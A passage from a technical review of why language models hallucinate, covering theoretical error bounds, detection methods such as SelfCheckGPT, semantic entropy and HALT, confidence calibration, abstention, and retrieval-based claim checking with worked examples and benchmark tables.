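The proof covers two kinds of mistake by the judge. If the judge accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, which adds to the model's error rate. If the judge rejects valid training text, the model must generate rejected statements as often as they occur in the training text, to within $\delta$. Valid statements make up at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ of the model's output that the judge would reject, since each has probability at most $1/|\mathcal E|$, so the rest must be errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

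If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the ratio is 0.5% and $\delta$ is 1%, the model generates errors at least 18.5% of the time. The theorem holds for any model, but the bound is useful only when $\delta$ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ should be small for base models, which have only had the initial training on text, because otherwise rescaling some of the model's probabilities would improve the training objective. Later training can change this, and its rewards may encourage guessing.

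"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also proves a version of the one-off-fact bound that covers prompts and "I don't know" answers. Unlike the 2023 bound, it is useful for birthdays, where each correct date has only 364 wrong alternatives. The 2023 formula subtracts a third term that is about 82% in this case, which makes that bound useless. Under the newer bound, a calibrated base model trained on 100 million examples, 20% of them birthdays that appear once, must err at least 18% of the time. The same theorem shows that some calibrated model errs at most 20.1% of the time, so the bound is nearly as strong as it could be.

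Other errors occur because a model is too weak for the task. A model that uses only the previous two words has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "out of", so across two matching sentences, one about a woman and one about a man, it must be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence can avoid this error. Better models can remove errors of this kind, but they can't infer a person's birthday if their training data never mentioned it.

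### Avoiding errors or covering every truth

A model can avoid errors by making only safe statements, but it then leaves out many true ones. To study this trade-off, theorists imagine a learner that sees true statements one at a time and would eventually see them all. The learner knows a countable collection of candidate worlds, each defined by the set of statements true in it, but not which one is real. As *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) recounts, E. Mark Gold showed in the 1960s that settling on the right candidate is mostly impossible for such a learner, because it sees no false statements and gets no feedback.

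Suppose a manufacturer's even serial numbers are all valid, while its odd ones are valid either up to some unknown limit or without limit. A generator that produces only even numbers makes no errors but misses every valid odd number. A generator guaranteed to cover all valid numbers must at some point start producing every odd number, and if there is a limit, some of those are invalid. Waiting for more examples doesn't help, because any finite list of valid odd numbers fits both possibilities.

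In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that for many collections of candidate sets, no generator can have both consistency and breadth. A generator is consistent if it avoids everything outside the true set. It has breadth if the chance that it can produce every unseen true statement approaches 1 as examples accumulate. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had already shown that consistency alone is achievable for every countable collection of infinite candidate sets. Their generator starts out broad but error-prone and later gives up breadth to avoid errors.

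Tolerating some errors doesn't remove the conflict between accuracy and breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every combination of error rate and breadth, some collection of languages allows that combination but nothing stricter. It is still an open question exactly when accepting more errors allows more breadth.

A travel assistant that recommends only a city's five best-known hotels may make no factual mistakes, but it is of little use to someone looking for anything else.

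### Detecting errors from true statements alone

A separate detector has the same problem, even though it doesn't have to generate anything. Suppose a model calls every serial number valid, and a detector that sees only valid numbers has to decide whether the model ever errs. If there is no limit on odd numbers, the detector must eventually settle on "no errors". Once it gives that answer, an adversary can stop showing new odd numbers, as if the limit had been reached, until the detector switches to "errors". The adversary then shows the next odd number and repeats the process. Every number eventually appears, so the model makes no errors, but the detector never settles on an answer.

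Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that a detector given only true statements can detect hallucinations for exactly those collections of candidate sets in which a learner can identify the true set from such statements. This rules out most collections. Identification makes detection possible because, once the true set is known, a detector can go through all statements in order and look for one that the model produces and the set excludes.

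The other direction of the proof uses a working detector to identify the true set. It first discards every candidate set that is missing any true statement seen so far. The remaining candidates may still contain false statements, so the proof runs the detector on each one as if it were a model's output, and the detector eventually flags those that do. Eventually, the first candidate in the list that passes both tests is the true set.

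Labelled false statements make detection possible for every countable collection, provided the detector receives every possible statement in some order, each with a correct label. The detector reports "no errors" until it reaches a statement labelled false that the model produces. If the model produces any such statement, the detector will reach it after a finite time.

This result is a good reason to collect wrong answers as well as right ones, but it doesn't guarantee that a detector trained on a few thousand of them will work. The detector in the proof only looks for statements already labelled false, so it never has to recognise new ones. It also gives a single verdict on the whole model, while a deployed detector has to judge each answer. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

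### Right answers lost to weak discrimination

Real detectors only partly separate right answers from wrong ones, so a system that withholds wrong answers also withholds some right ones. Yona and colleagues estimated how many by simulating 25,000 answers, of which 25% were wrong. They drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. The scores had an AUROC of 0.71, and cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

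The 5% in the simulation is a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. The error rate among released answers is higher, as the figures for 1,000 questions show:

| AUROC | Right answers released, out of 750 | Wrong answers released, out of 250 | Error rate among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 360 | 50 | 12% |
| 0.85 | about 540 | 50 | about 8% |
| 0.95 | more than 712 | 50 | under 7% |

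The loss at 0.71 can also be calculated directly. With the simulation's distributions, a threshold $\tau$ on the unadjusted scores lets through a share $(1-\tau)^{1.3}$ of wrong answers and discards a share $\tau^{1.8}$ of right ones. Cutting wrong answers from 250 to 50 means letting through 20% of them. This requires a $\tau$ of about 0.71, which discards about 54% of right answers, close to the simulated 52%. To reduce the error rate among released answers to 5%, the system would have to discard about 97% of its right answers.

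These figures are an illustration, not a theorem, because two scorers with the same AUROC can lose different numbers of right answers. The loss depends on how the scores of right and wrong answers overlap near the threshold. Designers should therefore plot the whole curve for their actual application, as Yona and colleagues recommend.

They also conjecture that models may never be able to perfectly separate their true answers from their errors. As evidence, they cite errors that models make with high confidence, and detectors that read a model's internal activations but generalise poorly to new data. Other researchers think that models do encode the truth and that better methods will extract it. Nobody has proved either view.

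### Abstaining, looking things up and bounding the average error

Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. Their bound doesn't apply to this system because its output doesn't match the distribution of ordinary text, so it is not calibrated in their sense. Xu and colleagues also concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition counts its refusals as errors. Bowen Xu objects that people want more from an intelligent machine than stored answers, which is a fair complaint about usefulness but doesn't show that abstention is impossible.

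Looking things up also changes the assumptions. A birthday that appeared once or never in training is no longer arbitrary for a system that can consult the civil register. Xu and colleagues state that their theorem for individual models does not apply when a model gets information about the ground truth from outside its training examples. The source must reflect the ground truth, however, because a model with a fixed database is still one computable function, and someone could construct a ground truth on which the combined system hallucinates. For summaries and other answers based on a supplied document, Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why errors must occur, because a checker can compare the answer with the document and filter out mistakes.

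A bound on the average error is also compatible with all of these theorems, since it allows some errors and can count an abstention as safe. If a base model invents at least 18% of birthdays, a filter could still keep false dates below 5% of all questions by withholding enough answers, and conformal prediction can set the filter's threshold with a marginal guarantee. A filter that can't tell true dates from invented ones at all would have to withhold more than 70% of the true dates to stay below 5%.

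## Uncertainty signals: repeated answers, stated confidence and token probabilities

A filter that withholds invented birthdays needs a scorer that ranks true dates above false ones. Some scorers use no outside evidence, only signs that the model is uncertain. A developer can repeat a question and check whether the answers agree, ask the model how confident it is, or read the probabilities it assigned to its tokens.

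These signals rest on the assumption that a model reliably produces facts it has learned and otherwise picks among plausible alternatives. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that was asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. It sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They use the term "confabulations" for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily in this way. A model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time, which leaves no variation to detect.

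### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, designed a detector that needs only text. The developer gets an answer, then asks the same question $N$ more times at a temperature high enough to produce variety. A program splits the original answer into sentences and compares each sentence with every extra answer. In one version, a natural language inference (NLI) model does the comparing. This is a small classifier that judges whether one text entails another, meaning that the second follows from the first, or contradicts it. If it gives a sentence and the $n$-th extra answer a raw score of $a_n$ for contradiction and $b_n$ for entailment, the sentence's hallucination score is

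$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{e^{a_n}}{e^{a_n}+e^{b_n}}.$$

Another version asks a language model whether each extra answer supports the sentence, then averages the results, counting "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. If 12 of 20 extra answers support the sentence that Afonso II's mother was Urraca, its score is 8/20, or 0.4. An extra answer that never mentions the mother also counts as a "no", so this version can flag a true detail that the model seldom includes.

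Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, then labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found errors in 73% of them. They measured detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of flagged sentences that are wrong as the detector catches more of the errors. Flagging sentences at random scores 73 out of 100. Measures based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored between 81 and 88, the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT scored 92.5, and the version that prompts a language model scored 93.4. On this test, both versions of SelfCheckGPT, which use only text, outperformed the measures that need grey-box access to token probabilities.

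The version that asks a language model also needed far more model calls. The passages average eight sentences, so with 20 extra answers it makes 20 generations and 160 comparisons per passage. Using four extra answers instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76. The NLI version avoids the 160 comparison calls because its classifier is small enough to run locally.

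### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of an answer. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, instead scores a question by how widely the model's answers spread over different meanings. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the question $M$ times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Dulce" joins "His mother was Dulce of Barcelona". An NLI model or a language model judges this, and has to compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group.
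3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

If the interface returns log-probabilities, the probability of a group $C$ is the total probability of the sampled answers $s$ in it, rescaled so that all groups add up to 1:

$$P(C\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{s\in C}P(s\mid x)}{\sum_{C'}\sum_{s\in C'}P(s\mid x)},\qquad \text{SE}(x)=-\sum_{C}P(C\mid x)\,\ln P(C\mid x).$$

With text alone, $P(C\mid x)$ is simply the share of the $M$ answers that fall in group $C$. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version works about as well. Suppose ten answers about Afonso's mother fall into three groups:

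| Meaning | Answers | Share $p$ | $-p\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urraca of Castile | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Dulce of Barcelona | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Teresa of León | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differed. Without the grouping step, a model that named Urraca in ten different wordings would score 2.30 instead of 0.

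Grouping can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The program put these in separate groups and wrongly signalled a confabulation. Small samples can also hide variation. With only ten answers per run, a model that gives a different answer 10% of the time will have a semantic entropy of exactly 0 in 35% of runs.

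The score of 0.90 applies to the question, so it is the same whether the system shows the user Urraca or Dulce. A developer who wants a score for a single answer can use its group's share, which is 0.6 for Urraca and 0.3 for Dulce.

The 2024 tests covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google queries and school mathematics, and used six open-weight models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Across all 30 combinations of model and subject area, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning.

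For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions, with the claim itself counted among the answers. These scores separated true from false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

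### Newer tests of repeated answers

Later results depend heavily on the task and the model. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.88 for semantic entropy on trivia questions, using four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) lists results for the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B on three other tasks. Semantic entropy scored 0.78 on conversational questions about a text, 0.55 on questions about Wikipedia passages and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, on news summaries. The NLI version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.91, 0.65 and 0.68 on the same tasks. Summaries are probably hard for semantic entropy because two good summaries of an article can select different facts, so neither entails the other.

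Repeated answers do better on calibration. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open-weight models on science and mathematics questions, many requiring several steps of reasoning. They drew ten responses per prompt and measured confidence as the share that reached the same conclusion. This share tracked the rate of correct answers across models and subjects. The other three methods they tested, including stated confidence, did not do so reliably.

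Grouping was easy in this benchmark because every answer was a number or a verdict on a multiple-choice option. Müller and colleagues expect more grouping errors with open-ended text. They also warn that agreement is misleading when a model makes the same mistake every time, and that a question with several valid readings can produce disagreement without any error.

### Asking for a percentage

A model can state its confidence in the same response as its answer, so asking for it adds almost no cost. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested stated confidence on 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, or for each option on multiple-choice questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

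This average combines overconfidence on hard questions with underconfidence on easy ones. To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues told each model a person's sex and the age that person had reached, had it guess the age at death, and asked how likely the guess was to be right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They took the true chances from US life tables. The models' average stated confidence rose from 34% for a margin of 1 year to 81% for 20 years, while the true chance rose from about 10% to 92%.

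The five reasoning models did much better on this task than the six chat models. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true chance of being right, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. Their expected calibration error was 0.037, compared with 0.150. To compute this error, researchers group answers by stated confidence, then average the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in the group.

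The life-span task may make the reasoning models look better calibrated than they are, because the question itself shows that a 20-year margin is easier than a 1-year margin. A question about a medieval king's mother gives no such clue to its difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a calibration error of only 0.025 on life spans, but *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 0.235 when the model judged whether scientific claims were true. Differences between the prompts may explain part of this gap.

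Many models also use very few confidence values. In the life-span task, 91% of chat models' values and 61% of reasoning models' values were multiples of 5%. On the longer science questions, Müller and colleagues found that most stated values were high and, for models without reasoning training, unrelated to whether the answer was right. Some reasoning models did slightly better, especially OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss family. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that reasoning models mostly state the same few values whether their answers are right or wrong, even after training aimed at calibration.

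Two methods can reduce inflated confidence, but both require access to the weights, so customers of a proprietary model cannot use them. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflated confidence to a small set of internal components, and adjusting only ten of them greatly improved calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a preparatory training stage that teaches the model to use a wide range of confidence values, based on its own repeated answers. This improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

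Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, report more encouraging results for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models made simple binary judgements, such as whether a sentence was positive or negative, or whether it was missing a "the", and then rated their confidence on a five-point scale. In every task, the ratings helped separate right judgements from wrong ones.

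Servajean and Servajean also measured how far the confidence ratings fell short of the best possible. They used $d'$, a standard measure from psychology of how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of sentence, and meta-$d'$, the $d'$ that an ideal judge of its own answers would need to produce the same ratings. The ratio meta-$d'$/$d'$ is 1 if the ratings use all the information behind the judgement, and it was below 1 for every model and task.

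The ratio helps when comparing models because a model that is better at a task has more information to base its confidence on. Its ratings may then have a higher AUROC even if it is no better at judging its own answers. GPT-5's $d'$ for missing words was more than twice that of the other two models, but the differences in the ratio were too uncertain to show that GPT-5 was better at judging its own answers.

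### Asking whether an answer is true

A related method, P(True), uses one extra call to show the model a question with a proposed answer and ask it to choose between "A. True" and "B. False". The score is the probability the model gives to the token for "True", so the method needs grey-box access. A developer who can see only the text can repeat the true-or-false question and count how often the model chooses "True".

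Farquhar and colleagues tested a version in which the prompt also listed ten sampled answers and up to 20 examples labelled true or false. This version had an average AUROC of 0.698, well below that of semantic entropy, although it seemed to improve with model size. In the benchmark by Müller and colleagues, many models gave nearly every answer a score close to 1, whether or not the answer was right.

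Wang and colleagues combined the true-or-false probabilities with a second check. They had the model write some explanations assuming a claim is true and others assuming it is false. If the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model has learned that Canberra is, both sets of explanations should name Canberra. An NLI model measures how often the explanations contradict each other. The combined score lowered the calibration error from 0.235 to 0.129 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims, and from 0.394 to 0.208 for GPT-4o-mini on claims that require several facts. These errors are still large, and the method needs log-probabilities, which several newer proprietary models don't provide.

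### Sequence probability and token entropy

Using token probabilities requires no extra calls if the interface returns them. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which penalises long answers. In Müller and colleagues' benchmark, the task with the shortest responses averaged 286 tokens, and an answer of that length would have a probability of 0.06 even if every token had a probability of 0.99. They found the same problem in a more elaborate method that multiplies together a confidence value for each token, whose scores for long answers were close to zero whether the answers were right or wrong.

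One remedy is to average the log-probabilities instead, but an average can hide one doubtful token in a long sentence. Suppose a sentence has four tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one, the name "Urraca", with 0.6. The average of $-\ln p$ is 0.11. If the model adds 15 more tokens at 0.99, the average drops to 0.04, while the maximum stays at 0.51. In the GPT-3 test by Manakul and colleagues, the maximum was better than the average at finding false sentences, scoring 87.5 against 83.2.

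Token entropy uses the alternatives as well as the chosen token:

$$H_t=-\sum_{w}p_t(w)\ln p_t(w),$$

where $p_t(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ at position $t$. If the model gives Urraca 0.6, Dulce 0.3 and Teresa 0.1, the entropy is 0.90, the same value that semantic entropy took ten calls to estimate. The two match here because each name is a single token that settles the answer. Elsewhere, token entropy also rises when the model could start a sentence with either "His" or "Afonso's", which has nothing to do with whether the answer is true.

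Training can also remove the information these measures need, and rescaling the scores afterwards cannot restore it. Müller and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, often leads it to put almost all its probability on one multiple-choice option, whether or not that option is right. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities more spread out.

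Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025) uses a prompt that describes a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles and leaves the model to fill in the colour of a randomly drawn marble. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%. GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched off, always favoured the more common colour. Guessing that colour is sensible, but a probability near 100% is badly wrong when the true probability of red is about 50%.

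### HALT

Shapiro and colleagues argue that averages and maxima discard useful information about where uncertainty rises and falls in an answer. Their detector, HALT, treats the log-probabilities as a time series. For every token, it takes the 20 log-probabilities the interface returns and adds five summary numbers, including the rank of the chosen token, the entropy among the alternatives and the change in uncertainty since the previous token. A small neural network with 5 million parameters processes these 25 numbers per token in both directions. It averages its internal states over the 15% of positions where they are strongest, then outputs a probability that the answer contains a hallucination.

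The network learns from about 60,000 labelled responses covering chat, summaries, question answering and text written from data tables. Shapiro and colleagues tested it on these tasks and six others, including mathematics and programming. They report macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed errors against false alarms and gives sound and hallucinated answers equal weight. HALT scored 0.67. The best classifier that used only summary statistics of the same log-probabilities scored 0.43, so the order of the values helps. A detector 30 times larger that reads the text scored 0.64.

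HALT's overall AUROC was 0.72. On the three tasks where SelfCheckGPT scored 0.91, 0.65 and 0.68, HALT scored 0.65, 0.90 and 0.59, respectively, so neither detector is better on all three. Shapiro and colleagues ran HALT themselves but took the SelfCheckGPT figures from another paper, so small differences between their scores mean little.

In most of these tests, Shapiro and colleagues fed existing answers from various sources into Llama 3.1 8B and used the probabilities Llama gave to each token, rather than those from the model that wrote the answer. HALT can therefore work with black-box access, like other scorers that run on an open-weight model. However, its labelled answers come from datasets that predate today's flagship models.

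A detector trained on one scoring model's probabilities may not work well with another's. When Shapiro and colleagues ran the detector trained on Llama's probabilities on those from Qwen 2.5 7B, its macro-F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.54, just above the 0.51 of weighted random guessing. Training a new detector takes only minutes on one graphics processor once the labelled responses are available.

### Access, calls and labels compared

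The AUROC ranges in this table come from different models and datasets, so they show how much each signal varies rather than which is best.

| Signal | Access | Extra calls per answer | Labels needed to compute it | Measured discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | Text | 20 in the original test | None | AUROC 0.65–0.91 |
| Semantic entropy | Text | About 10, plus grouping | None | AUROC 0.47–0.88 |
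| Stated percentage | Text | None | None | Correlation with true chance on life spans: 0.48 (chat), 0.94 (reasoning) |
| P(True) | One token's probability | 1, or 11 with sampled answers | None, or up to 20 examples | AUROC 0.70 on average |
| Average log-probability | Chosen tokens' log-probabilities | None | None | AUROC 0.46–0.63 |
| HALT | Top 20 log-probabilities, or an open-weight model that scores the text | None | About 60,000 responses | AUROC 0.59–0.90 |

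Shapiro and colleagues measured scores of 0.46 and 0.63 for average log-probability on two datasets, while HALT reached 0.61 and 0.71. A developer needs labelled answers to choose a sensible threshold, even for signals that can be computed without labels.

### Errors that a model repeats or states with confidence

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original answer. In models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. If this pattern continues, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the errors that better models make. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and a higher temperature would probably have shown some of the self-consistent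 errors to be inconsistent.

They then measured how well each signal separates right answers from both kinds of error, using four models and two sets of questions:

| Signal | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Average log-probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the repeated errors, because these are defined as errors on which all samples agree. The other two declines are more informative, because the definition does not refer to token probabilities or the model's judgement of its answer.

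Models also make confident errors on questions they are able to answer. *HACK* (2025) found that when a model hallucinated despite having the correct knowledge, it was highly certain in 9% to 43% of cases, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. In one setting in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), about 20% of a Mistral model's hallucinations had a probability above the threshold that best separated hallucinations from correct answers. Some also had low semantic entropy, so combining the two signals would not have caught them.

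A second model may not share the error, so a developer can ask it the same question and flag disagreements, using text alone. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. This figure comes from a single pair of older models, and other pairs may share more errors.

Tan and colleagues also trained a classifier on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B as it processed answers by Qwen2.5 7B. The classifier detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for one trained on Qwen's own activations. Llama received only the text of the answers, so this approach does not need the weights of the model that wrote them.

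### Why entropy alone cannot support strict abstention

A score can have a good AUROC and still fail to reduce errors to a low level. Phillips and colleagues found that many of Qwen3 4B's trivia answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of almost exactly 0. The AUROC was still 0.84 because most of the other errors had higher scores.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 answers have an entropy of 0 and that 60 of those are wrong. The strictest threshold that releases any answers releases all 500, with an error rate of 12%. A developer who wants 5% cannot reach it by tightening the threshold, because that would release nothing. Phillips and colleagues found a similar limit when Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions. Abstention based on entropy could not bring the error rate among released answers down to 15% without withholding nearly all answers.

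To fix this, they added a correctness probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations for the question to predict whether its answer will be right. They trained it on labelled answers and fitted a second classifier that combines its prediction with the entropy score. The probe often gave different scores to answers that all had an entropy of 0. On trivia, the probe alone had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy for Qwen3 4B (0.89 against 0.84) but a lower one for Llama 3.2 3B (0.81 against 0.88). The combination usually did better than either signal and lowered the error floor. The clearest exception was on the hardest medical questions, where adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably bring the error rate closer to the target.

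The probe needs white-box access, so a team using a proprietary model would need a different second signal, such as agreement with another model. The team would also have to test the combination, because Phillips and colleagues studied only short answers from small models.

No score in this family guarantees anything by itself, however well it separates correct answers from wrong ones. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy does not guarantee factuality, and Shapiro and colleagues warn users not to treat a low HALT score as proof that an answer is correct. Choosing a threshold on labelled data does not necessarily create a guarantee either. Phillips and colleagues chose the loosest threshold that met the target error rate on held-out examples, but when they used entropy alone, the error rate on new questions was sometimes well above a strict target. Conformal prediction can turn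 a score into a bound by allowing for this sampling error, but it cannot separate answers with the same score. To guarantee an error rate of 5% among released answers in the example above, the system would have to withhold all 500.

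## Checking claims against sources

Checking an answer against an outside source can catch errors that measuring the model's uncertainty misses. If a model names Urraca as Afonso II's mother ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is 0, but a genealogy of the Portuguese kings still shows that the answer is wrong. A developer can include the source in the prompt or compare the finished answer with it. Both approaches use only text, so they work with any proprietary model.

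### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies sources before the model answers. A search system looks for relevant passages in a collection of documents. It can match keywords or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software adds the best passages to the prompt alongside the question, and the model then writes its answer.

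Giving a model the right document can make up for much of the knowledge it lacks. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models for short biographies of little-known people. When the prompt included the person's Wikipedia page, Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

That test always supplied the right page, which a real search may not find. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, explain that this is a particular problem in law because a passage can closely match the wording of a question but come from the wrong state or be out of date. Even with the right passage, the model may ignore it. For example, it may state a rule that appeared far more often in training than the exception the passage describes.

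### How often retrieval products still hallucinate

Magesh and colleagues tested three RAG-based legal research tools on more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Vendors of such tools had advertised RAG in 2023 and 2024 as a way to avoid hallucinations, and one had promised "hallucination-free" citations.

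Legal research tools also made many errors in newer tests. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested AI tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in US states. Westlaw AI got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw AI's most common error was reporting laws that did not exist. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the existing laws it was asked about. These scores count every kind of wrong answer, so they do not show whether hallucination has become more or less common since 2024.

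Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, studied eight systems built for research, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four models. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one faulty claim, meaning one that was unsupported or contradicted. GPT-5 with keyword search did best overall, with faulty claims in 8% of its answers on a national civil code and 20% on the EU's data protection law. On the EU law, only 1.5% of its claims were faulty on average, but its answers averaged 18 claims each, which explains the higher share of answers with an error. Replacing keyword search with an embedding search raised that share from 20% to 36%, so the choice of search system can matter as much as the choice of model.

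Web search removes some kinds of error better than others. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, asked models difficult questions over several turns and required citations. Search cut the overall hallucination rate from 60% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 54% to 38% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. On questions about research papers, they also separated claims with a bad reference from claims whose content the source did not support:

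| Model | Bad reference, without search | Bad reference, with search | Unsupported content, without search | Unsupported content, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28% | 6% | 74% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 7% | 84% | 30% |

With search on, the models rarely invented a paper but often misreported its contents. One reason is that they could not open PDFs directly from the search results. Newer models may do better.

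A link next to an answer is weak evidence that the answer is correct. The start-up Oumi analysed 4,326 Google searches on behalf of the New York Times, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The AI-written summaries above the search results were right 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Google disputes the study, saying it has "serious holes".

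### One answer through the checking pipeline

Because RAG doesn't prevent all errors, a developer may want to check the answer after the model writes it. Suppose a model writes: "Afonso II became king of Portugal in 1211. He was the son of Sancho I and Urraca of Castile." A checker checks these claims in four steps.

1. Split the answer into claims, replacing pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone.
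2. Search for evidence on each claim. Here, the search finds this passage: "Afonso succeeded his father, Sancho I, in 1211. His mother was Dulce of Barcelona, and his wife was Urraca of Castile."
3. Have a judge, which is usually another model, decide whether the evidence supports each claim.
4. Delete or rewrite the claims that fail.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Afonso II became king of Portugal in 1211. | "succeeded his father, Sancho I, in 1211" | Supported |
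| Afonso II was the son of Sancho I. | "his father, Sancho I" | Supported |
| Afonso II was the son of Urraca of Castile. | "His mother was Dulce of Barcelona" | Contradicted |

Deleting the third claim leaves "He was the son of Sancho I." Rewriting it gives "He was the son of Sancho I and Dulce of Barcelona." If the passage did not mention Afonso's mother, the judge could neither confirm nor refute the claim, and the developer would have to decide whether to keep it.

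Researchers developed this procedure largely to measure models. FActScore, a benchmark from 2023, splits a biography $y$ into a set of claims $A_y$ and reports the share that Wikipedia supports:

$$\text{FActScore}(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbf{1}[\text{Wikipedia supports } a].$$

The example scores 2/3. A model can raise this score by making fewer and safer claims, so researchers often also measure how much relevant information an answer contains. SAFE, from 2024, uses Google instead of Wikipedia. According to Fan and colleagues, a model writes a search query and reads the results five times for each claim before judging it.

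### Bad splitting

Splitting an answer into claims can distort a claim or remove the context needed to check it. If the splitter produces "He was the son of Urraca of Castile", a search engine cannot identify "he". Language models seldom make such mistakes. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 needed surrounding text to make sense.

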